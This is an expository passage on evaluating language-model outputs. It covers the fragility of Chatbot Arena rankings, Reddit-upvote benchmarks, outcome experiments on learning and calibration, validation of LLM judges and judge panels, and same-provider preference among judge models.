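With gaps as small as 15 points, first place may depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader in an older public dataset of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes. Testing even every pair of votes would take more than 1.6 billion recalculations of the ranking, so they approximated each vote's influence with a formula. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the result.

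Removing two votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

In both of the votes that decided first place, a version of GPT-4 lost to a far weaker model, once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and once to a version of StripedHyena (ranked 45th). Upsets like these affect scores most because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability of a win. The gap is 0.5 for a loss to an equal and 0.95 for a loss to a model that it should beat 95% of the time.

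| Data | Who judged | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Nobody (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | A model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena (websites) | Users | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Users | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | A model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
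| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change it. The basketball results are a useful comparison because taste plays no part in who wins a game, yet 17 games out of nearly 110,000 decide which team comes first. A fragile first place shows that the top two are almost level. The votes can still be informative, and the ranking of GPT-4 above Vicuna was never in doubt.

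MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions, produced a much more robust ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged the answers and the questions were designed to separate good models from bad ones. The experts can't be the main reason, because when a model judge replaced them, changing the leader still took 1.67% of the judgments, far more than on any of the arenas. The questions may have helped, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. Huang and colleagues found that rankings were more robust when the scores were further apart.

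They recommend asking voters how confident they are, and removing prompts that don't help distinguish models. They mention poems and film recommendations as topics where taste may make the differences between top models less meaningful. Removing such prompts would give a steadier ranking, but it would also remove the ones that matter most to an evaluator who cares about prose.

More votes would reduce each vote's influence, and Arena has introduced stricter filters since it collected these votes. But near-ties will remain as long as several companies have models of similar quality. Near-ties also benefit developers who test several private variants on Arena and release the one with the best score, since a variant can score highest by luck.

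### Upvotes on stories

Readers also vote on fiction outside the leaderboards. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, which has 18.9 million subscribers, people post story ideas, others write the stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turns these upvotes into a test for automatic judges of creative writing. Each item is a pair of human-written stories, and the judge must pick the one with more upvotes.

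A raw count of upvotes depends on much besides the story. A story that went up early has had more time to collect votes, for instance. Fein and colleagues used several rules to deal with this:

- Each story had at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and no more than 2,048 tokens.
- They dropped pairs in which the upvotes differed by less than 25%.
- The winner had to be the story that its author posted later, so extra time could not explain its lead.
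- In 65% of the remaining pairs the winner was the longer story, so they removed pairs until winners were as often shorter as longer.

The last rule is an alternative to style control. Arena keeps every vote and subtracts an estimated effect of length, while Fein and colleagues discard data until length no longer predicts the winner. Their method is simpler but has the same weakness. If good stories on the forum tend to be longer because they develop their plots, balancing the pairs by length also removes some of the difference in quality that the test is meant to measure.

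The test set had 2,480 pairs, all from 2023 or later, and the training set had 43,827 older pairs. Guessing would pick the winner 50% of the time. The best model judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked it 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 and between 56% and 60% for small open models. Reward models that Fein and colleagues trained on the older pairs reached 78%, although they were far smaller than Claude. When they trained a reward model to explain its reasoning before choosing, accuracy fell to 72%.

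The filters mattered more than the amount of data. Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on less filtered sets of up to a million pairs. Accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule about posting times, and at 70% with that rule but without balancing lengths. The second model mostly chose the longer story, which shows how surface features can predict human labels.

It is hard to say how good 78% is, because some of the answers in the test are close to random. A story with 14 upvotes counts as the winner over one with 10, but if 24 readers each picked one of the two stories at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about 54% of the time. Many of the losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes, so the test may contain many pairs like this, which nobody could predict reliably even with excellent taste.

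Fein and colleagues also tested whether the reward model's rankings match other readers' preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the researchers paired the stories that the reward model ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. They showed the pairs to 46 people in Britain and the United States, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. The readers chose the higher-ranked story 57% of the time and the lower-ranked one 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this task.

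So the upvotes reflect some of what other readers prefer, but not much. If the measure were good, readers should easily tell apart the stories it ranked best and worst out of 64, yet they still chose the worst four times in ten. The stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o may have been too similar for the choice to matter. The reward model may also have learned what Reddit users in particular like. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or surprising humour, while many losers felt dry or confusing. Grammatical errors didn't generally distinguish the losers.

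Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people upvote for social reasons as well as literary ones. Reddit also tends to show popular stories first, which brings them more readers and more votes. The rule about posting times partly corrects for this, because each winning story had to get more votes than one posted earlier.

### Appeal, accuracy and expertise

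A model's clear lead on a leaderboard is good evidence that similar voters would choose its answers again on similar prompts. It is weaker evidence of what people unlike those voters would choose, such as older people who have never compared two chatbots.

Votes are weaker evidence of accuracy, because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer. The patient in the antibiotics example can see that response B is thorough, but can't tell whether its list of symptoms is correct. Votes probably reflect accuracy better for code and arithmetic than for medical advice, because a programmer can run the code before voting and most people notice a wrong sum.

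Votes also don't capture what happens later. A visitor to Arena usually votes before trying the recipe or sending the email. Showdown's users are in the middle of a conversation they care about, but they too choose as soon as they have read the answers. Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) partly by what users do, such as whether they download the resulting file or ask the agent to try again. A download doesn't prove that the file was good, but it is a decision the user made for their own purposes.

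Leaderboards with "expert" in the name don't necessarily measure expert opinion either. Arena's Expert leaderboard uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning, and other leaderboards sort prompts by occupation, including one for writing and literature. Arena selects the prompts for these leaderboards, not the voters. A lawyer or a tenant could ask a detailed question about a lease, and their votes would count the same. Scale AI knows its users' education, but a degree doesn't make someone a judge of prose. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment also had degrees, and they preferred the AI excerpts that the trained writers rejected.

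## Outcome experiments: whether preferred explanations work better

An evaluator of explanations can wait and measure what the reader learned instead of relying on immediate votes. If a patient can say a week later why an antibiotic would not have cured their cold, the explanation worked, whatever the patient thought of it at the time. Mathematicians agree closely on which proofs explain well, but their agreement doesn't show that anyone learns more from those proofs.

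An explanation can work in several ways, and each has its own test.

| Outcome | What the reader can do | How an experimenter tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Grasp the point now | Questions straight after reading, worded differently from the text |
| Retention | Still know it later | Similar questions after a week or a month |
| Transfer | Apply it to something new | A case that the text did not mention |
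| Prediction | Foresee what a system will do | Guessing the system's next output from its explanation |
| Decision | Choose better | The share of correct choices, including cases where the advice is wrong |
| Calibration | Trust an answer as much as it deserves | Estimates of how likely the answer is to be right, compared with the truth |

These tests can have an answer key even though there is no single correct explanation. The experimenter should assign readers to explanations at random, because readers who choose the longer one may already be more motivated.

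### Felt and measured learning

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to 149 Harvard students. In the lecture, an instructor solved sample problems as fluently as possible while students listened and filled in a handout. In the active class, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor gave the same solutions.

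Half the students had the active class on one topic and the lecture on the next, and the other half did the reverse. The two instructors also swapped methods. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question multiple-choice test.

After the active class, students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after the lecture, but they scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test. If both measures follow a bell curve, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time and would report having learned less about 65% of the time.

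Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the smooth presentation as a sign of learning and their own effort as a sign of failure. Of the 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active class disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, by 0.51 standard deviations. This is weaker evidence, because students who rate how effective the teaching was are close to rating how much they learned.

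The result compares two teaching methods, so it doesn't mean that students who felt they had learned more than their classmates had learned less. How much students felt they had learned matched their test scores more closely among those who already knew more physics.

Other studies of active teaching give mixed results. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, found that students were more knowledgeable and confident after an active workshop but no more satisfied, although only 39 students filled in the questionnaire. In the randomised crossover trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active session. They had all completed a degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning.

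A chatbot could explain why antibiotics fail or first ask the patient to guess. The patient might learn more by guessing first and still vote for a chatbot that gave the answer straight away.

### Predicting a system and deciding with its help

Researchers often test whether people understand an AI system's explanations by asking them to predict what the system will decide. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether this test gives the same result as letting people make decisions with the system's help.

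Participants saw 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether the share of fat in each meal was above a given percentage, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained half of its judgements by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's judgement. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or a list of ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar meals. In the second, 65 people judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's advice and explanation. With this task the preference reversed, and 63% preferred the list of ingredients.

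The second experiment also included 37 people who saw either no explanation or no AI advice at all. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with advice and 74% with advice and an explanation. The two kinds of explanation differed mainly when the advice was wrong:

| AI's advice | Correct decisions with similar meals | Correct decisions with ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78% | 81% |
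| Wrong | 63% | 48% |

People therefore preferred the explanations that made them worse at catching mistakes. Overall accuracy in this experiment was about the same with both kinds of explanation, because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about six percentage points higher with the similar meals. An evaluator who tests explanations only with correct advice would miss the difference in how well people catch mistakes.

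Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made participants study the explanations more closely. A quiz could have the same effect, since patients who expect one probably read more carefully than they would at home.

### Longer explanations and confidence

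Length affected votes far more than any other style feature that LMSYS measured. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether longer explanations help people judge if an answer is right. In their experiments, 301 people each saw a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

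In the experiment on length, 179 of these people saw three kinds of response. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

To measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues used the area under the curve, or AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

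Here $C_{\text{right}}$ is a person's confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is their confidence in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Long explanations made people more confident in the answers than short ones did. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as probable if length affects confidence as if it doesn't. But long explanations didn't appear to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well they did this, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

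Both AUC figures are low partly because of the experiment's design. Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the model sounded regardless of whether it was likely to be right, so a confident tone was sometimes misleading. With the models' ordinary explanations, people reached an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for their answers reached 0.75 to 0.78. The comparison between lengths is still fair because each length came with the same mix of tones.

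People told right answers from wrong ones better when the researchers kept only the cases in which the tone matched the model's internal confidence. This better calibration didn't make their choices more accurate on the exam questions, where they also had to choose an answer themselves. Most didn't know the subject, so they could distrust an answer without knowing which one to choose instead.

These results suggest one reason long answers win votes, although nobody in the experiment chose between two answers. They also suggest that training on such votes could make wrong answers more convincing.

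### AI tutors

Students sometimes learn more from the teaching they like better. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) is a randomised trial by Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues that compared an AI tutor with an active class. Kestin and Miller had also worked on the Harvard lecture experiment. Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more in less time with the tutor. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), the average test score afterwards was 4.4 with the tutor and 3.6 with the class, and students reported more engagement and motivation with the tutor.

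In that trial, a satisfaction survey would have identified the better method. Deslauriers and colleagues had similarly written that nearly all students would probably prefer a week of one-to-one sessions with a human tutor to their usual classes, and that such tutoring is known to work better.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain in learning but no clear change in student satisfaction or engagement. Satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations lower with the AI (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.10), and engagement was 0.07 lower, both indistinguishable from no effect. A university that looked only at satisfaction would have missed the gain in learning. But the satisfaction scores came from end-of-term evaluations of the course or instructor, so students may have liked the AI itself more than the scores suggest.

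Satisfaction can also rise without a clear gain in learning. In *Learning ophthalmic anatomy with AI-generated visual resource*, students without medical training were more satisfied with AI-generated pictures and thought they had performed better, but their test scores were not conclusively higher. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) cites a similar result for Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system that increased engagement but did not teach significantly more than reading in the short term.

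Evaluators should also test students after the help has ended, because students who do better with help haven't necessarily learned anything. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reviews randomised trials of AI feedback, and in one of them almost all the benefits disappeared once students stopped receiving the feedback.

Many evaluations include no test of learning. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English. Teachers mostly approved of the AI's comments and students mostly clicked "like", but the two groups showed no significant tendency to favour the same comments. The study had no control group and no tests before and after, so it can't show whether teachers' or students' approval better predicted learning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) examined 100 conversations between students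 and ChatGPT and found that satisfaction did not correlate with any of four measures of teaching quality. Those measures came from the text of the conversations, so they may not track learning either.

### Ratings and expectations

What people hear about a model before they use it can also affect their ratings. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people in the United States. Each person used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Public rankings determined which model in each family was top, middle or bottom.

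Participants first read a page that gave a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, the page described the model they were about to use. Another 54 read about a stronger model from the same family, so their model was "oversold". For example, someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. The remaining 54 read about a weaker one, so their model was "undersold".

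Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a target picture, writing a message applying for a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny phrases. The best entry in each task won $10. GPT-5 scored every entry three times, from 1 to 5 on four criteria such as persuasiveness or amusement, and the researchers averaged the scores.

Each step up in the actual model raised the work's quality score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the model's description, from undersold to accurate or from accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

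The ratings did depend on the page, at least at first. Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average when the page oversold it and 4.79 when the page undersold it. The corresponding averages for usefulness and ease of use were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, ratings of oversold models had fallen and ratings of undersold models had risen. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but didn't close. They don't tabulate the final averages, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

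They then looked for what predicted the change in each person's ratings. A coefficient of 0.5 in this table means that a predictor value one standard deviation higher goes with a change in ratings half a standard deviation higher.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's entries | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
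| Growth in confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither quality coefficient is distinguishable from zero. Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure expectations at least as much as they measure the model.

Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because a change in a rating is different from the rating itself. Suppose one person reads that a model is excellent, finds that it is, and rates it 6 both times. Another reads that a model is poor, finds that it is, and rates it 3 both times. Both people's ratings match the quality of the model they used, but neither person's rating changed, so an analysis of changes would find no link to quality.

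The link with expectations is also less surprising than it looks, because saying that a model exceeded your expectations is almost the same as raising your rating of it. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales, but the same general impression could still have shaped both answers.

Noise in GPT-5's scores could also have hidden a link with quality. Three people rescored 54 entries for each task, and any two of them correlated at about 0.30 on average. GPT-5 also correlated at 0.30 with the average of all three, which Morabito and colleagues take to mean that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But an average of three raters contains less noise than one rater's scores. If raters correlate at $r$, a fourth person's expected correlation with that average is

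$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1 + 2r)/3}}$$

which is about 0.41 when $r$ is 0.30. GPT-5 did better than a fourth person would have on the pictures, but only about half as well on the messages and the funny phrases. Its scores still contained some information, since they rose with the strength of the model.

The page also changed how people worked. On the funny phrases, users of oversold models sent more, shorter messages, and their final entries stayed closer to the model's wording.

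Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but none of their participants compared two unnamed answers, as Arena's voters do. Expectations could influence those voters only if they recognised a model from its style. The findings apply more directly to satisfaction surveys inside a product, where users know which model they are using.

### Testing the antibiotics responses

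Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 200 patients with colds to read one of two responses. Half get response A, the short paragraph with the burglar, and half get response B, the longer one with headings. Each patient rates the response's clarity right after reading it.

A week later, the hospital phones them and asks why an antibiotic would not have helped. It also describes two cases that neither response mentions, a child with chickenpox (which a virus causes) and an adult with a bacterial bladder infection, and asks whether an antibiotic could attack the cause. Patients pass only if they get both right. Someone who remembers just "antibiotics don't work" will fail on the bladder infection. These invented results show how the measures could disagree:

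| Measure | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Average clarity rating, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Explains why the drug fails | 55% | 40% |
| Gets both new cases right | 45% | 30% |
| Names two symptoms that need a doctor | 15% | 50% |

Patients gave B the higher immediate rating but did better on the quiz with A. A patient could repeat the burglar analogy without seeing what it implies for a bladder infection, so the new cases test whether patients understood the explanation. A leads on these cases by 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 28), so the hospital can be fairly sure that A is better on this measure, but not by how much.

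B does better on the symptoms, which A never mentions. The experiment can't show whether it matters more that patients understand antibiotics or that they recognise a dangerous symptom. The hospital has to decide that itself, or ask for a third response that teaches both.

### Costs and limits

Outcome experiments are slow. A vote takes seconds, while this quiz takes a week and 200 patients, and detecting smaller differences requires many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, the hospital would need nearly 400 patients for each response. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic experiments take time and money and could slow research down.

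The results also depend on what readers already know. A nurse could pass the quiz without reading either response, so including many nurses would make A and B look equally good. The anatomy study had this problem, because about three-quarters of the medical students in the AI group had reached the test's ceiling before they started. Testing everyone beforehand reveals such cases, but the evaluator still needs readers who have something to learn, and the best explanation for them may not be the best for experts.

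A developer who knows the test questions can also tailor a model's responses to them. A response that drilled patients on chickenpox and bladder infections would score well on the two cases without explaining anything else. Deslauriers and colleagues guarded against this by having one researcher write the tests from a list of learning objectives, without seeing the teaching materials, and by not showing the tests to the instructors. A hospital could do the same and use new cases each time it tests a model.

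Purely aesthetic qualities, such as the burglar's charm, have no outcome of this kind. An evaluator could record whether readers finish a story or come back to it a month later, but that would only show that they liked it.

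## Validation studies of language-model judges and judge panels

The hospital's quiz takes a week and hundreds of patients, while a model judge can score thousands of explanations in an afternoon. Evaluators who want to use the judge usually check it against people first:

1. They have several people rate each of a few hundred responses.
2. They combine each response's ratings into a single label, often the majority's choice.
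3. They have the judge rate the same responses.
4. They calculate how often the judge's ratings match the labels, with or without a correction for chance.

If the judge matches the labels well, it then rates responses that nobody has labelled. But a judge can match the labels for the wrong reasons. In the antibiotics example, most users voted for response B, which was the longer one, so a program that always picks the longer response would have agreed with them.

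### Labels that surface features can predict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple programs could guess which of two responses a label favoured in public collections of labels. The programs used only length, punctuation, formatting, hedging words and short sequences of characters. Random guessing would be right half the time. On the human votes in MT-bench, the best program was right on 67.4% of 2,575 pairs. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, it was right on 62.4%.

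RewardBench's designers tried to stop length from giving away the answer but overcorrected, so always choosing the shorter response is right on 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench, which includes each response in three styles, was the hardest to predict, at 54.7%.

The MT-bench result doesn't prove that voters chose by length. Longer answers may have been better on those questions, and Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations. Short character sequences can also pick up some vocabulary, so the predictors may not have been completely blind to content. Still, the result changes how impressive a judge's agreement is. Chen and colleagues propose subtracting the surface predictor's agreement with the labels from the agreement between people:

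$$\text{validation power} = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{surface}}$$

Suppose two people agree on 80% of pairs, and a predictor that uses only surface features, such as word count, matches 67% of the votes. The gap is only 13 percentage points, so a 70% match is weak evidence that a judge uses anything beyond those features. The evaluator can learn more by looking separately at the pairs the predictor gets wrong, because a judge that relies on the same features will also get most of those wrong.

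### Invariance and sensitivity

A more direct test is to edit a text and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Chen and colleagues argue that a valid judge must keep its verdict when the edit leaves the quality unchanged, and change its verdict when the edit changes the quality. If $J(x)$ is the verdict on a text and $J(x')$ is the verdict on the edited version, the two measures are

$$S = P\big(J(x') = J(x) \mid \text{quality unchanged}\big)$$

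$$R = P\big(J(x') \neq J(x) \mid \text{quality changed}\big)$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has $S = 0$ and $R = 1$. Chen and colleagues report the two measures separately because averaging them would give both of these useless judges 0.5.

The experiment concerned overclaiming in scientific text, not style. Some edits widened the scope of a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others strengthened the claim by deleting "may", adding a word like "substantially" or removing the conditions under which researchers had observed the effect. A third group changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses, which should make no difference.

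Chen and colleagues had a language model write the edits and a model from another family check them. Three people then judged independently whether each edit made the sentence stronger than the evidence supported. Any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to preserve it.

Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. For each judge, Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for turning grades into verdicts so that the judge's verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits. The last column of the table shows how often each judge gave the same grade when asked again.

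| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | |

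On average, the judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts, though they changed their verdicts almost six times as often after these edits as after harmless ones. The table also shows that reliability doesn't ensure that a judge will detect flaws. Llama 4 Scout nearly always repeated its grade but detected fewer than one in ten overclaims, while Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most and repeated its grade least often.

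The judges detected wider scope more often (38%) than greater strength (26%). All seven showed this difference, though for one it was negligible. They were worst at detecting a deleted hedge, which changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. In a medical explanation, replacing "may help" with "helps" can change a patient's decision.

The average invariance of 0.945 is less informative than it looks, because Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs to keep invariance high. Looser cut-offs would have raised sensitivity and lowered invariance. They also excluded two kinds of harmless edit, both of which lengthened the sentence, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits left the claim unchanged. The experiment therefore can't show that judges ignore length. None of the seven judges was its developer's strongest model, and a stronger one might notice more. The abstract reports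 that prompting a model for accuracy affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that they did not measure this.

### Testing a judge of analogies

The same method could test a judge of explanations. Response A compares taking an antibiotic for a cold to slashing the tyres of a burglar who came on foot. Changing "on foot" to "by van" makes the analogy imply that the drug would work, because slashing the tyres would stop the burglar from driving away. The two versions have almost the same length, tone and structure. A judge that gives them the same score for explanation may be rewarding a vivid image without checking what it implies. Replacing "burglar" with "thief" should leave the score unchanged.

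An analogy explains something by matching its parts to the parts of something familiar. Here, the tyres stand for the bacterial parts that an antibiotic attacks, and the burglar on foot stands for a virus, which lacks them. An evaluator can break these matches one at a time.

A subtler edit would compare taking the antibiotic to locking the door after the burglar has left. The analogy still describes a useless action, but for the wrong reason, so a patient might conclude that the antibiotic would have worked if taken sooner. A judge that only checks whether the action in the analogy is futile would miss this error.

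These edits test whether the judge notices a broken analogy. Testing whether a sound analogy helps readers takes a quiz with new cases. Edits are also harder to design for prose style. Chen and colleagues used only kinds of edit on which their annotators agreed at least 75% of the time. Most readers would probably agree that shuffling a paragraph's sentences makes it worse, but they may not agree about removing the burglar. If they don't, the evaluator can't say which way the judge's verdict should change.

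### When more than one rating is acceptable

Reducing each response's ratings to one label, the second step of the usual check, can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a single rater finds several ratings reasonable. In one task, raters label online comments as toxic or not toxic. A comment that tells someone to read up on the subject could be sensible advice or a put-down, so a rater might accept either label.

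In this invented example, people and two model judges rate such a comment many times. The first three columns show which labels they accept as reasonable. When they accept both labels but must choose one, people answer "not toxic" and judge 1 answers "toxic".

| | Only "toxic" | Either | Only "not toxic" | Answers "toxic" if forced | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
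| Judge 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge 2 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Judge 1 finds each label reasonable exactly as often as people do, but judge 2 matches their forced answers better. Suppose a website wants to hide any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic. It should hide this one, and it would if it used judge 1. But if it chose its judge by comparing forced answers, it would pick judge 2 and leave the comment up.

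Guerdan and colleagues compared eight models as judges of online comments. When the models were ranked using forced choices, where raters must pick a single label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh. When the ranking allowed for every label a rater might accept, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about the comments were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral's were. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and 11 rating tasks, and reports that the largest loss from choosing a judge by forced choices was 31%.

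However, the people in these datasets had only given forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of values taken from the model judges, which they could ask both for a single label and for every label they would accept. After rating a summary as not fluent, a judge would also accept "fluent" between 10% and 53% of the time, depending on the model. The results therefore show that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting a much worse judge, but how often this happens depends on how people choose when both labels seem acceptable.

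The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that it's impossible to determine from forced choices alone how many raters would have accepted either label. If the evaluator already has a large set of forced choices, it helps to add a small sample of items rated both with and without the "maybe" option. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, having both kinds of answer for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as having both for every item.

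### How much a panel adds

Evaluators who distrust a single judge can average the scores of several. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, when many evaluators relied on GPT-4 alone. Their panel combined Command R, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, three smaller models from different companies. They reported that the panel matched human judgements better than a single large judge and cost less than a seventh as much.

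Averaging works because one judge's errors can cancel another's, but this depends on how similar the errors are. Suppose each of $n$ judges gives a text its true score plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges correlate at $r$. The variance of the panel's average error has $n$ terms from the judges individually and $n(n-1)$ terms from pairs of judges:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}$$

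A panel of $m$ judges with unrelated errors would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two expressions equal gives the panel's effective size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Nine judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Ninety would be worth 1.98, and adding more could never bring the total above two, because the effective size can't exceed $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.2, nine judges would be worth about 3.5. An evaluator therefore gains more from one judge that makes different mistakes than from several more that repeat the panel's existing ones.

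To estimate $r$, the evaluator needs human ratings, because judges can agree either when they are all right or when they all make the same mistake. The evaluator can subtract the human rating of each text from each judge's score and correlate the differences between judges. Noisy human ratings will make the judges' errors look more correlated than they are, because the same noise goes into every difference. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this problem.

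### Same-provider preference in a medical study

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used a panel to judge how chatbots respond when a patient leaves something out. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question. The judges agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65.

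GPT-5.5 accepted 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges accepted 70% of them on average. Part of this gap of 16 percentage points reflects general leniency, because GPT-5.5's acceptance rate for other models' replies was also about five points higher than the other judges'. Subtracting this leaves about 11 points of extra leniency towards its own replies. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

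Afrasyab also tested whether the four models together favoured their own replies more than chance would explain. He calculated the apparent favouritism for each of the 24 ways to pair the four judges with the four models. The true pairing showed the most, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24 (p ≈ 0.04), the lowest p-value this test can produce with four models. GPT-5.5's preference for its own replies, tested alone, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

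The study included only one model from each company, so a judge's preference could be for its company's models, for its own replies or just for a familiar style. Whatever the reason, a model's rank can change when it is the only judge. GPT-5.5 rated its own handling of missing information as bad in 14% of conversations, which put it second-best of the four models when it judged alone. The other three judges rated it as bad in 30%, which put it third. The full panel also put it third, and removing any one judge did not change the order of the four models.

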